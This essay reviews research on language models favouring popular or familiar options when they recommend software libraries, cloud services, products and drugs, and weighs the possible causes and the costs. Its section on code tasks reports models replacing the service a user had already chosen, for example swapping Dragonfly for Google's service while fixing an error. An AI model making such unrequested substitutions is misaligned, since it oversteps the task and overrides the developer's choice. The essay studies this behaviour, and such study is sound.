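When a developer's code already uses a particular service, a model working on that code should normally keep it. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, tested how reliably seven models, the newest from 2024, do this. They collected 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition, cloud hosting and sending email, with at least five services for each. In one task, the model wrote new Python code without seeing any existing code. In five others, it worked on code that already used a particular service, for example by correcting an error or adding tests.

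For the task without existing code, they measured how unevenly the picks were spread over the providers with the *Gini index*, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σ_i (2i − n − 1) x_i / (n Σ_i x_i)

Here n is the number of providers and x_i is the number of times the model used provider i, with the providers sorted from least to most used. If five providers receive 5, 5, 10, 20 and 60 of 100 picks, the weights (2i − n − 1) are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the numerator is −20 − 10 + 0 + 40 + 240 = 250. Dividing by 5 × 100 gives an index of 0.50, compared with 0 for equal shares.

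The median index in the study was 0.80, which shows strong concentration, but how strong depends on the number of providers. With five providers, 0.80 is the maximum and means that one of them receives every pick. With 20, the index is also 0.80 if four share the picks equally and the rest get none. Zhang and colleagues count every provider that appears at least once in a scenario, so rarely picked providers also raise the index. In the example above, a sixth provider with almost no picks would raise it from 0.50 to 0.58, although the model's behaviour would barely change.

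About 79% of the speech recognition programs used Google's services. The prompts asked for "open-source services", so a paid cloud service could count as a poor fit. However, in an example that the researchers print, the model's code accesses Google's service through SpeechRecognition, an open-source Python package. Part of Google's lead may therefore reflect a preference for a familiar package rather than for Google itself.

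Popularity does not explain the results for cloud hosting. Zhang and colleagues cite market shares of 32% for Amazon and 23% for Microsoft. The models used Amazon's services in more than 30% of their programs, but Microsoft's in only 2%.

### When models replace the user's choice

In the five tasks with existing code, the models replaced the user's chosen service in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama-3.1-405b to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Existing code thus usually kept the models from switching to the services they favor, as it did in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. But a developer who uses a model many times a day would still occasionally get a replacement they hadn't asked for.

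The rate depended on how much code the model had to rewrite. It was only 0.3% for adding tests or new functions, and highest for correcting errors and for translating the program into Java. Some of the replacements in translated code were probably necessary, because the scenarios include Python libraries that have no Java version. Corrections are better evidence of an override, since the user wants the same program without the error. In the case that prompted the study, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to correct a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool, and rewrote the program to use Google's service instead.

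Google was the most common replacement, but it made up only 14.9% of replacements, and the distribution of replacements did not significantly match the models' picks for new code. Many replacements may be side effects of heavy rewriting. The 2.0% therefore measures how often models changed a service without being told to, and is only partly a measure of popularity bias.

A newer test examines a different kind of context, a list of the alternatives. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 20 tasks that several cloud providers' services could perform. Ten of the models come from companies that sell such services or have close ties to one that does. The researchers measured how much more often these models chose the affiliated services than the three unaffiliated models did. This comparison removes any preference for a popular provider that all the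 models share, so popularity does not explain any preference that remains.

The excess reached 18.8 percentage points when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote single programs, and 39.2 points when it worked as an agent and wrote ten files in a row. Adding documentation of services from several providers to the prompt did not reliably make the models' picks more even. For agents, it cut the excess from 51.0 to 10.6 points with Amazon's Nova Pro, but raised it from 13.1 to 19.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

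The first file an agent writes also becomes context for later ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google services made up 90.3% of its choices in four later files whose tasks did not depend on the first. Catal and colleagues see a risk that early choices tie a project to one provider. Without a comparison, the figure doesn't show that the first file influenced the later ones, because a model that prefers Google might have chosen it anyway. Using one provider can also be sensible, since it saves the developer from managing several accounts and bills.

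### Popularity labels on worse options

Added information can also move a model away from the best option. Wang added a claim of popularity to one of two equivalent tools, so the model could follow the claim without making a mistake. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, attached such claims to options that were deliberately worse. In their shopping test, one product met every requirement in the user's request, and each of the others missed one. The models first chose from the plain list, then from the same list with a claim of high sales added to one of the worse products.

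| Model | Correct picks without the claim | Correct picks with the claim | Odds of a correct pick fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 62.5% | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 55.5% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 66.5% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% | 71.0% | 3.5 |

(Tang and colleagues give the drop for Gemini 3 Pro as 24.5 points, but the two accuracies in their results differ by 28.5.)

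As a control, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to a worse product instead of a sales claim. Accuracy changed by between −3.5 and +7.0 points, so the loss from the sales claims was not just a reaction to extra text. In a similar test on choosing the best research paper, claims of popularity cut accuracy by 8 to 25.5 points. Small effects in these tests are less reliable because accuracy on plain lists varied a lot between runs, from 72 to 94% for Gemini 3 Pro in the shopping test.

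Judged by fit, following the sales claim was a mistake, because the popular product failed one of the request's stated requirements. Sales figures can still be of some use to a shopper, since many buyers may have noticed a quality that the description leaves out.

The size of the best option's lead also matters. In a third test, on job applicants, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 11.5 points when an authority endorsed a worse candidate who lacked one of three qualifications. When the worse candidates lacked two, the endorsement had practically no effect. Tang and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with claims of popularity, but the result suggests that such labels matter most when the options are close, as they often are in choices between software libraries.

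### Plans already in place

Whether an option already exists can also sway a recommendation. Researchers at the University of Waterloo tested 11 models with nearly 55,000 prompts about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy. According to the university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the models approved of going ahead with a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place, but only 34% when it was new. The odds of approval were about 4.5 times as high for existing plans as for new ones (2.3 versus 0.5).

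If the two groups of plans were otherwise alike, this is a large effect for a single fact. Favouring existing plans may still be reasonable, because ending one can waste money already committed and disrupt the people who rely on it. Replacing a working software library also takes effort. A fair test would state these drawbacks in both versions, so that the model does not have to guess them. Seth Wynes, one of the researchers, says that favouring the status quo might be very good in areas such as proven medical advice, but that climate policy needs change.

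The models recommended an electric car more often to a user in Norway, where such cars dominate new sales, than to one in Canada. In both countries, however, they recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. In Norway this is the opposite of favouring the locally popular option. The models may have learned mostly from text about places and years in which petrol cars were the norm, and one word about the user's country may have only partly outweighed that.

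## Finding out why the model prefers a familiar option

A model can favor pandas for several reasons. The name may have appeared more often in its training data, post-training may have rewarded ordinary answers, or the model's code may work more often when it uses pandas. These causes all produce the same counts in a test without context, so a tester needs an experiment in which they would lead to different results. That usually means changing a model's training data or comparing copies of one model saved at different stages of training.

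| Possible cause | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training text | More text about an option raises its share, even if the text doesn't praise it | One training experiment without a control; otherwise correlations |
| Raters who like typical answers | Preference training widens the lead of the answer that was already likeliest | Ratings show the liking; tests of models before and after are mixed |
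| Developers' choice of training data | Picks follow the mix of data that a developer selected, not public usage | An argument from public figures, with no experiment |
| Imitation of people's choices | Reports that most people choose an option raise its share more than plain mentions do | Experiments with reports in the prompt, none with training text |
| Skill with the option | Picks follow the model's success rate with each option | Indirect hints |

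These causes can act together, and one can contribute to another. For example, when a library appears often in training text, the model also gets more practice at using it.

### A prior multiplied by fit

Because pretraining favours whatever appears often in the text, a model already leans towards some options before it reads a request. This lean is the *prior*. The task information then shifts the probabilities according to how well each option seems to fit:

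P(i | task) = prior_i × fit_i / Σ_j (prior_j × fit_j)

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two libraries, the odds that the model picks pandas are the prior odds divided by how many times better Polars seems to fit. The table applies this to two invented models, which pick pandas 90% and 99% of the time without context.

| How many times better Polars fits | pandas share, starting from 90% | pandas share, starting from 99% |
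|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 90% | 99% |
| 6 | 60% | 94% |
| 20 | 31% | 83% |
| 200 | 4% | 33% |

Polars becomes the more likely choice only when it fits more than 9 times better for one model and more than 99 times better for the other. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the existing code changed the odds by a factor of about 129,000, which would overcome almost any prior.

The model also learns its estimates of fit from text. The formula is Bayes' rule, and fit_i is how often tasks like this one occur among programs that use option i. If most people with very large tables used pandas anyway, a model that had learned this pattern perfectly would still favour pandas for large tables, even if pandas ran slowly on them. A weak response to task information can therefore come from what people wrote as well as from a strong prior.

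The prior also depends on the question. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) had a *base model* (one that has only been pretrained) complete two sentences 20 times each. After "A well-known web browser is", it wrote Chrome 10 times. After "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it wrote Firefox 13 times. How often a name appears in training text overall is therefore a poor guide to its prior in a request for advice, and how often it follows words of advice should be a better one.

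### Prompts with no content

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues measured the prior by itself. They showed GPT-3 two film reviews, one labelled negative and one positive, and then put "N/A" where the next review should have been. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

To correct the bias, they divided each label's probability by its probability in the empty test. If a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative", dividing gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected answer is "Negative". In the formula above, the division removes the prior and leaves the fit. The correction raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points.

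Part of the prior seemed to come from word frequency. In a test where 14 topics appeared equally often, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose topics more often when their names were more common in ordinary text (correlation 0.67). This evidence is only suggestive, because the test covered few topics and did not vary word frequency.

The same division could be applied to library picks, but it wouldn't always improve them. It assumes that every answer is equally likely before the model reads the task, which was true of the 14 topics by design. If most people who ask about data tables are better off with pandas, the prior contains useful information, and removing it makes the picks worse.

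An empty prompt may also not be neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of asking whether one sentence follows from another. Putting "N/A" in place of both sentences makes them identical, so the model reasonably leans towards yes. A request for a library "for a project" has a similar problem, because somebody who gives no details may well be a beginner with a small project.

Recent models can favor one option so strongly that correcting for it is impractical. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models told to choose evenly among options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some requests, the top option's score was more than 14 above the next, which at a temperature of 1 means odds of over a million to one. The study traces this to post-training. The option a model picks without context therefore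 reflects all of its training, so a strong preference in such a test can't be attributed to word frequency alone.

### Known names against invented ones

Researchers can isolate the effect of familiarity by offering a model names it cannot have seen before. In an experiment in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose among ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. One brand was real, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were invented. The researchers checked the invented names by searching the web and asking models whether they recognised them. The three models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

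The name caused these picks, since nothing else differed. In tests by Blankenstein and colleagues, however, replacing the names of services with gibberish had small and inconsistent effects, probably because most of the services were already obscure.

But a known name differs from an unknown one in more than familiarity. Training text about CeraVe includes reviews and doctors' advice, and a careful shopper would also prefer a brand with a record to nine without one. The experiment shows that a known name beats an unknown one, but not that the number of mentions matters between two real brands, a comparison closer to the choice between pandas and Polars.

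### Training a model on text about one service

Blankenstein and colleagues tested the effect of the number of mentions directly by further training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one service that identifies the language of a text. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote this training text as documents of roughly 1,200 words, in styles such as blog notes, how-to guides and troubleshooting checklists. Each document mentioned the service's name often and repeated or paraphrased its description. The researchers then reran the earlier requests with the same settings.

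The service's share of picks rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and to 12.8% by the end, so its odds of being picked grew by a factor of about 24. Its share was still below the 20% it would have if all five services were picked equally often. If equal shares count as unbiased, the extra training may have reduced the bias, depending on which services lost picks. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that exposure affects the choice but explains only part of it.

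This is the most direct evidence that exposure in training affects picks, but it has a serious gap because no comparison model was trained on the same amount of text about something else. Any further training can disturb a model's earlier preferences, and a service that starts at 0.6% has hardly any room to fall. The training text also repeated the description the model later saw in its list of options, and how-to guides tend to present a product favourably. A better experiment would train a separate copy of the model on each of the five services, using equally neutral text, and check whether each copy then picked its own service more often.

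Two thirds of the training text added less than one percentage point to the share, so the share did not grow in proportion to the number of mentions.

### Memorised films and headlines

Other studies look for a link between what a model has memorized and what it recommends. Many tests of recommender systems use MovieLens-1M, a public file of one million ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,883 films. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to reproduce entries from this file, such as the title for a given film's ID number. GPT-4o gave the right title for 81% of the films and Llama-3.1 8B for under 4%. Popular films were easier to recall. GPT-4o gave the right title for 89% of the most popular fifth of films and 64% of the least popular fifth.

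The researchers then hid a fifth of the ratings and asked each model to recommend films to the same people. GPT-4o's top recommendation was one of the hidden films 28% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4o mini. Models that had memorized more of the file generally made better recommendations, and Di Palma and colleagues warn that memorization may be inflating the results.

Across the nine models, recommendation accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.77 with memory of titles but only 0.45 with memory of who rated what, which would help more with this task. With nine models, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.45. Llama-3.3 70B remembered the fewest ratings, about 2%, yet had the third-best accuracy. Larger models also tend to remember more and recommend better, so memory and accuracy could be correlated even if neither causes the other. The study reports how accurate the recommendations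 were, not how popular the recommended films were, so it can't show that memory leads to popular picks.

*Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (Ishihara, 2026) measured that link more directly. Ishihara fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 20 million reading sessions from Nikkei Online, a Japanese news site, to write the headline of the article a reader opens next. From 193,815 different starting headlines, the model produced only 20,689 different continuations, compared with 101,026 different articles that readers most often opened next. One garbled headline made up 13% of the model's output.

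The model tended to reproduce headlines more closely when they were frequent in the logs (correlations of 0.30 to 0.33), and closely reproduced headlines appeared more often in its output (correlations of 0.20 to 0.31). The first correlation may partly reflect guessing. A model that guessed popular headlines whenever it was unsure would be right by chance more often when the correct headline was popular, and it would then seem to have memorised that headline.

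Ishihara also trained a version on sessions in which no target headline occurred twice, and it produced nearly twice as many different headlines. But removing the repeats had shrunk the training data to about a hundredth of its original size, and exact matches with the readers' choices fell from 2,461 to 81. As Ishihara acknowledges, the change could come from the smaller amount of data. A fair comparison would require a random sample of the same size with the repeats left in.

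### Raters who like typical answers

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns from example answers. It then moves to *preference training*, in which the model learns which of two answers a rater considers better. If raters like familiar wording, this stage could further increase the probability of outputs that were already likely under the base model.

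Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write a rater's score for answer y to request x as its true quality plus a bonus for being typical (leaving out a noise term):

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_base(y | x)

Here π_base is the probability that the base model gives the answer, and α is the strength of the bonus. Preference training raises the scores while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to where it started. In theory the best result is the starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Inserting the score above gives

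π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When two answers are equally good, only the first factor matters, and it works like a lower temperature. If α equals β, for example, γ is 2, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. When Polars is better for the task, the quality factor can outweigh the first factor.

To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. But even when two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may be clearer or better organised, in which case part of the bonus is deserved. Raters also scored whole answers, so the ratings don't show whether they prefer an answer because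 it names a famous product.

### Models compared before and after post-training

If raters' tastes were the main cause, variety should fall mostly during preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each training stage of Olmo 3, all of which are public. The table shows the average change over 15 kinds of task, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

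| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 |

Most of the loss of variety happened before the model was trained on raters' comparisons between answers. Karouzos and colleagues link the steep drop in the Think version to the example answers it was trained on, which came from only two other models. Some of the loss is an improvement, because a trained model makes a narrower range of mistakes. On one set of short Python tasks, only 38% of the loss remained when incorrect solutions were excluded.

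The example answers used in fine-tuning seem to strengthen a model's existing leanings more easily than they create new ones. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each of five subjects, such as time. When that metaphor used the image the model already favoured, the image appeared in 48 to 92% of its later answers. When it compared the subject to food, which the model never did by itself, a single example had no effect. For the subject of time, the researchers had to repeat the example five to seven times before it had an effect. The leanings come from pretraining, but the researchers' preliminary analysis found that an image's frequency in the pretraining text did not predict which image the model would favour.

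Models don't always narrow their answers, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some give answers more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data.

Many developers now use models as raters, which could create a feedback loop if training also strengthened those models' preference for predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested for this stronger preference in two families of small open models. Post-training made the models' own stories 7 to 25% more predictable per token to a model from the other family. When the models judged which story was better, post-training increased their preference for predictable stories by less than one percentage point, and the data make a rise of more than about 5 points unlikely. This weakens the case for a loop, at least for stories and for models of this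 size.

The clearest evidence against the idea that models simply prefer typical options comes from brands. Parikh asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. When told to name a running shoe brand, the models mostly named Nike, but when asked to recommend one and then pick, they mostly chose Brooks. The most common answer differed between the two prompts in 26 of the 42 categories, usually changing from the market leader to a smaller or more specialised brand. For project management software, it changed from Trello to Asana.

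Parikh then followed three open models through their training stages, giving each a short list that included both brands. Supervised fine-tuning left the choice mostly unchanged. Preference training moved it by 11 to 24 percentage points towards the brand that the 102 models recommend. It also tended to increase the preference for brands that were less obvious to the base model, though the correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.23.

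If raters favored famous names, that would have the opposite effect, moving the model's pick toward the market leader. Yet Zhang and colleagues' formula could still hold, because it concerns the answers that are typical for the specific request. Parikh measured how obvious a brand was when the base model had to name one, but when the preceding text was worded as advice, the base model already preferred Firefox to Chrome. Sharpening that preference would also move the pick away from the market leader. Settling this would require comparing the gains in preference training with the base model's probabilities when it is asked for a recommendation.

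The new preferences can't have come from many direct examples. In 260,000 pairs of answers used for preference training, the better answer recommended the eventually favoured brand only three times. Parikh suspects the preferences came from the models that judged the answers. One of the three models studied learned from GPT-4o's ratings, and its picks moved 8 points towards GPT-4o's favourites. The other two, which had no single judge, showed no clear shift towards the favourites of the model that wrote many of their preferred answers. One of the three did not change the picks it wrote until the reinforcement learning that followed preference training, although its probabilities had moved earlier.

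### Whether public code explains the preference for Python

Twist and colleagues doubt that Python's frequency in ordinary training data can explain why models use it in 90 to 97% of small tasks. Models learn code largely from GitHub, where Python became the language with the most contributors only in 2024. An even sample of GitHub should therefore give a more balanced mix of languages. They suspect that model developers favour Python when they select training data, or encourage its use in post-training.

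Python's share of all public code is therefore too small to explain the preference, but a model's prior depends on text that resembles the request. A short task in plain English followed by a program is typical of tutorials, forum answers and exercises, and Python may be far more common there than on GitHub as a whole. Suppose Python makes up 70% of such text and JavaScript the other 30%. Sharpening with γ = 3 would raise Python's share to 93%, even if developers did nothing to favor it. The drop in Python's share on tasks taken from comments in Java code fits this explanation.

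No one has tested either explanation directly. For a model with public training data, such as OLMo, researchers could count how often each programming language follows descriptions of this kind in the data, then compare those counts with the languages the model writes code in before and after post-training.

### Copying what people choose

A model might also favour pandas because its training text contains statements that most people use it. This differs from how often the library is mentioned, since a library could appear in thousands of error reports without anybody recommending it.

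Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy human preferences they are told about. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that these were worth exactly the same but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the sure amount was also 10, so that following the human preference did not reduce the expected winnings, 37.5% of the runs followed it. When the sure amount was 5, so that following the preference halved the expected winnings, 17% still did.

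In a second experiment, the choices described in the prompt revealed no preference. People chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two were worth the same. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred a human preference in every run. Yechiam and Tarabeih regard this as copying without logic. However, the prompt also stated that people "tend to treat them differently", and a human reader might read the choices as examples of that.

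Models that read a report of people avoiding losses became more reluctant to accept bets, and it made no difference whether the report covered 10,583 people or 43. Abstracts of scientific papers had a similar effect even when they described loss aversion as a bias, but in that test the prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract.

These are true experiments, so they establish that a report of people's choices can change a model's pick, as claims of high sales did in the shopping test by Tang and colleagues. But all the reports were in the prompt, so the experiments leave open whether similar statements in training text make models default to pandas. A researcher could test this by inventing a library and training two copies of a model, one on text that says most developers choose the library and the other on text that mentions it equally often without that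 claim.

### Picking tools that the model can use

The model may also prefer a familiar option because it uses that option better. If a model writes working pandas code more reliably than working Polars code, picking pandas is sensible even when Polars would suit an expert better. Post-training could teach this preference without any rater, because developers often reward code for passing tests. Suppose pandas code passes 90% of the time and Polars code 70%, and a pass earns a reward of 1. Pandas then earns 0.2 more on average, so with β = 0.1, the factor exp(r/β) multiplies the odds of choosing pandas by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.

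The evidence for this is indirect. In one version of their test, Blankenstein and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini a service drawn at random from the suitable ones instead of letting it choose. One weather service still got too few calls. They suggest that the model may have had trouble using it, but they did not check. In the tests by Li, Qiao and Gao, the models that avoided the "recipient_id" email tool may also have been judging which tool would work, but they relied on its listing rather than on experience with it.

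Researchers could test directly whether skill explains the preference by having the model solve the same tasks with each library, recording how often the code works, and checking whether the model chooses the libraries with the highest success rates when it is free to pick. Frequency would still confound the result, because the libraries a model has practised most are also the ones it has seen most. Researchers could separate the two by training a model on Polars exercises until it succeeds as often with Polars as with pandas. If it still picked pandas as often as before, lack of skill with Polars would not explain the preference.

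## Judging whether the familiar pick does harm

Why a model favours pandas is a separate question from whether pandas is a bad recommendation. A model could pick a library only because its name appeared often in the training data and still be right most of the time, since libraries that appear in a lot of text tend to have qualities users want.

### Popularity as evidence of quality

Wide use brings some benefits directly. A widely used library has more tutorials and answered questions, other libraries are more likely to work with it, and a new colleague is more likely to know it already. Wide use is also a sign of qualities that are hard to check in advance. People tend to drop a library that crashes or loses data, so if a library keeps millions of users, that is evidence that it is reliable. Companies that depend on it also have a reason to pay for repairs.

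Popularity can be a misleading sign of quality. A vast number of programs use Log4j, a Java logging library, but only a small group of volunteers maintained it, and its code contained a critical security flaw for eight years before the flaw was discovered in 2021.

The difference between popularity as a benefit and popularity as a sign of quality matters once the user has better information. A speed test on the user's own table replaces whatever popularity suggested about speed, but it doesn't make the user's colleagues more familiar with Polars.

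Suppose a popular tool is a better choice than a newcomer 70% of the time, counting all these benefits. If the request contains no other clue, always picking the popular tool is the best rule. Now suppose the user adds a fact that is four times as likely to come up when the newcomer is better as when the popular tool is better. The newcomer's odds were 30 to 70, and multiplying them by four gives 120 to 70. The newcomer is now the better choice with a probability of 120/190, or about 63%, so the model should recommend it. A model that still picks the popular tool will be right in only about 37% of such cases.

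Suppose each request comes with a test result that points to the better tool 80% of the time. The result favours the newcomer in 38% of requests (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). A model that ignores the results and always picks the popular tool is right in 70% of requests, while a model that weighs both kinds of evidence is right in 80%. The ten-point loss falls entirely on the 38% of users whose evidence favoured the newcomer.

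If the test were right only 65% of the time, a result for the newcomer would multiply its odds by less than two. The popular tool would still be ahead, and staying with the default would be correct. The mistake is to ignore evidence strong enough to reverse the pick, which in this example means evidence that favors the newcomer by more than 7 to 3. The 70% is invented, and a tester would have to estimate the real figure for each kind of tool.

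Users may ask a second model for more evidence, but this helps less than it seems to. If five independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, agree on one of two equally likely options, the odds that they are right are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If all five learned their preference from the same text, their agreement adds nothing and the odds stay at 7 to 3. Language models tend to favour similar libraries, so they probably fall between these extremes.

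### Older recommender systems as a comparison

The harm also depends on what people would use instead. For films, that is an older recommender system that learns from ratings or clicks. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, compared the two on MovieLens 10M, a public file of 10 million film ratings. For each user in five samples of 1,000, they gave four language models, all long since replaced, the user's viewing history and asked for ten films.

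Their standard is the user's own taste. Someone who watches mostly blockbusters should get blockbusters, so they measure how much more popular the recommended films are than the films that the user has already watched:

ΔM = mean of log φ(recommended films) − mean of log φ(watched films)

Here φ is the number of ratings a film has received. The logarithm keeps a few hugely popular films from dominating the average. A score of 0 means no bias, and a score of 0.63 means that a typical recommended film has e^0.63, or about 1.9, times as many ratings as a typical film in the user's history. The hit rate in the last column reflects how often the ten recommendations included films that the user had rated but the researchers had held back.

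| Recommender | Popularity bias | Popularity relative to the user's own films | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 0.377 | 1.5 times | 5.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0.392 | 1.5 times | 8.1% |
| Claude 1 | 0.565 | 1.8 times | 5.7% |
| Older system, based on similar users | 0.630 | 1.9 times | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.682 | 2.0 times | 6.7% |
| Older system, based on similar films | 0.957 | 2.6 times | 28.2% |
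| Always the most popular films | 1.455 | 4.3 times | 1.4% |
| Random films | −4.020 | 1/56 | 0.1% |

Three of the four language models showed less popularity bias than either older system, but they were also far less accurate. Lichtenberg and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the language models being given only one user's history, while the older systems had learned from everybody's ratings.

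A recommender can have a low bias score and still serve users poorly. A program that drew 73% of its picks from the most popular films and the rest at random would score about zero, because 0.73 × 1.455 roughly cancels 0.27 × (−4.020). It would appear less biased than every real system in the table, but its picks would almost never be right. The comparison therefore shows that these language models leaned less towards popular films, but not that they were less harmful to users.

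Later work is more favourable about ChatGPT's accuracy. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 for 50 recommendations per user from collections of books, films and music. They conclude that ChatGPT-4 matches or surpasses older recommenders and balances novelty with diversity. For users with little history, both ChatGPT models were more accurate than the older systems and recommended more novel items. The novelty measures give higher scores to relevant items that few people have used, so this result also suggests that the ChatGPT models favoured popular items less than the older systems did.

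A developer who asks a chatbot for a library is like a new user, because the request usually doesn't include what the developer liked before. Without that history, an older recommender can do little more than suggest popular items. The result for new users is therefore more relevant to software, although it comes from films, books and music. Memorised ratings may also have inflated the models' accuracy.

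Language models trained further on recommendation data seem to behave differently. The studies that Wang and colleagues surveyed suggest that this training can make popularity bias worse. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from comparing these models with general-purpose ones, which learned about films from reviews and discussions that also cover films with small audiences. Training on ratings or clicks teaches a model how often each item occurs in the log, which is the source of the older systems' bias. Ishihara's news model, trained on reading sessions, also produced a much narrower range of headlines than readers chose.

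Different measurements account for some of the rest. Lichtenberg and colleagues compare each recommendation with the user's own taste. Di Palma and colleagues use measures such as the average number of people who have used the recommended items, which is high for a fan of blockbusters even if the recommendations suit that person. Their lists are also five times as long, which forces a model to go beyond the most obvious titles.

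Both studies also leave out picks that are missing from the catalogue. Di Palma and colleagues first removed every item with fewer than ten recorded uses, so a real but obscure book counts as missing and is left out too. If a model's most obscure picks are the most likely to be left out, the remaining list looks more popular than the one the user would have seen. Older systems aren't affected, because they can only recommend items in the catalogue. The filter therefore tends to make language models look more biased than they are.

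### What familiar drug brands would cost

The most specific estimate of harm to users comes from medicine. Sato, Ueda and colleagues, from Osaka Metropolitan University and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, published it in *Nature Health* in October 2026. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's announcement, *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), they analysed about 880,000 recommendations from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Llama 4 and the medical model MedGemma.

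*When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study whose design resembles the tests with equivalent online services. The researchers wrote more than 177,000 descriptions of fictional patients. Each named a disease and an *active ingredient*, the substance in a medicine that treats the disease, so the model only had to choose among products containing that ingredient. The descriptions covered 123 combinations of disease and drug, with an average of 5.5 approved products per ingredient.

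On average, a single product received 97.5% of the first choices, whereas equal shares would give each product about 18%. The share was this high across roughly 1,400 fictional patients per combination, so their different backgrounds and economic circumstances hardly ever changed the first choice.

The harm comes from which products the models picked, not from such concentration itself. If the products are interchangeable, a model that always picked the cheapest one would be just as concentrated and would save money. JST reports that the models tended to prefer brands to *generics*, the usually cheaper versions that other companies may sell once a brand's patents expire. Ueda told Wanjek that most of the recommended products were brands, drugs that rank high in Google searches and drugs with their own Wikipedia pages.

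The results separate familiarity from popularity more clearly than the software tests do. The models tended to overlook both the most prescribed drugs and newly approved ones, and some of their picks were no longer on sale, according to Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*. Only 29.7% of the recommendations matched real prescribing, according to 24 Канал's *Будьте обережні з порадами чат-ботів, бо ШІ, здається, хоче, щоб ви платили* (2026). In the United States, people write far more about brands, but generics fill about nine in ten prescriptions, so a model that mirrored actual use would have recommended generics much more often.

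The study does not establish that online visibility caused the picks. Famous brands are also older, more heavily advertised and more expensive, and a correlation cannot separate the effects of these properties from the effect of visibility. The request may also have contributed, because many generics are sold under the name of the ingredient alone. If a model already has the ingredient and must name a product, the brand may be the only distinct name it can give.

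To estimate the cost, the researchers replaced the products doctors had prescribed with the models' recommendations. This would raise what pharmacies pay for the analysed prescriptions by $55.6 million a year, which Wanjek puts at roughly eleven times the original total. The original total was therefore about $5 million, and the new one would be about twelve times as high. The ratio matters more than the dollar figure because the analysis doesn't cover the whole country's prescriptions.

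Pace instead describes the increase as just over 1% of spending. That figure cannot refer to all American spending on medicines, which runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The error may come from punctuation, since an elevenfold increase is about 1,100%, which would read as 1.1% in Italian, where the comma is a decimal sign.

A real increase would probably be much smaller. The simulation replaces every prescription, as though doctors always followed the models. American pharmacists can usually substitute an equivalent generic for a prescribed brand unless the doctor forbids it. Manufacturers also pay insurers rebates on many brands, and the price the pharmacy pays does not reflect them.

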